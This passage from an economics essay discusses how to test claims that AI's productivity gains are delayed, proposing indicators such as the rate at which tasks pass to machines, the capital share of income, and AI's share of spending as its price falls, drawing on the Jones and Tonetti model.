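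The argument that AI's economic gains are delayed is only useful if it includes a date by which they should appear. Messer (2026), an AI entrepreneur, argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the gains will take five to eight years to show up in the data, instead of the fifteen that computers took. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, that means between 2027 and 2030. If productivity growth is still about 2% in the early 2030s, this forecast will have been wrong. Someone who expects AI to follow the slower timetable of electric power could still hold the delay argument until the 2050s.

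### Series that would give an earlier answer

The Jones and Tonetti model suggests three quantities that should change before GDP growth does, or at least be easier to interpret.

The automation rate is the most direct indicator. At a σ of 0.3, each additional percentage point eventually adds about 1.4 points to growth, if investment keeps up. Suppose a statistical agency listed 1,000 tasks that people do today and checked every year which of them had passed to machines. After three years, people would still do about 950 of them at the historical rate of 1.7%, 885 at the computer industry's 4%, and 640 at the 14% implied by Anthropic's extreme scenario. Sampling error would be only about ten tasks, small enough to distinguish even the first two rates. Tasks that a person and an AI do together would be hard to classify, so recording how many hours of human work each task still needs would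 be better than recording a yes or no.

Data on the capital share are easier to find but harder to interpret. Automation raises the share and cheaper machines lower it, so a sustained rise would mean that automation is having the larger effect. A sustained rise would also strengthen the feedback loop. BLS reports that workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

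That record is not yet a sign of an AI explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the capital share had been rising since 2000, mostly before generative AI. The share of income that doesn't go to workers also includes profits from market power or temporarily high demand, which don't depend on how many tasks machines perform. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% over the year. Economists would have to separate these profits from the cost of using machines before treating the labour share as evidence of automation.

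The most direct test of the weak links would be how AI's share of income changes as its price falls. If σ is below 1 and AI keeps doing the same tasks, each fall in price should reduce its share of spending, as happened with computers after the dot-com boom. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. If prices fell as fast, AI would have to do 2.2 times as many tasks each year to keep its share constant if σ were 0.3, or 1.7 times as many if σ were 0.5.

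For now AI's share is rising from almost nothing, as expected for a new technology. Computers' share also rose before it fell. The test will begin once most firms have adopted AI, and it should count only what customers pay to use AI, not what investors spend on data centres. If the share then keeps rising while prices fall, either AI is still moving into new tasks very quickly or it replaces other inputs more easily than the pessimists assume. Telling these apart would require a record of which tasks AI does, but both would point to faster growth.
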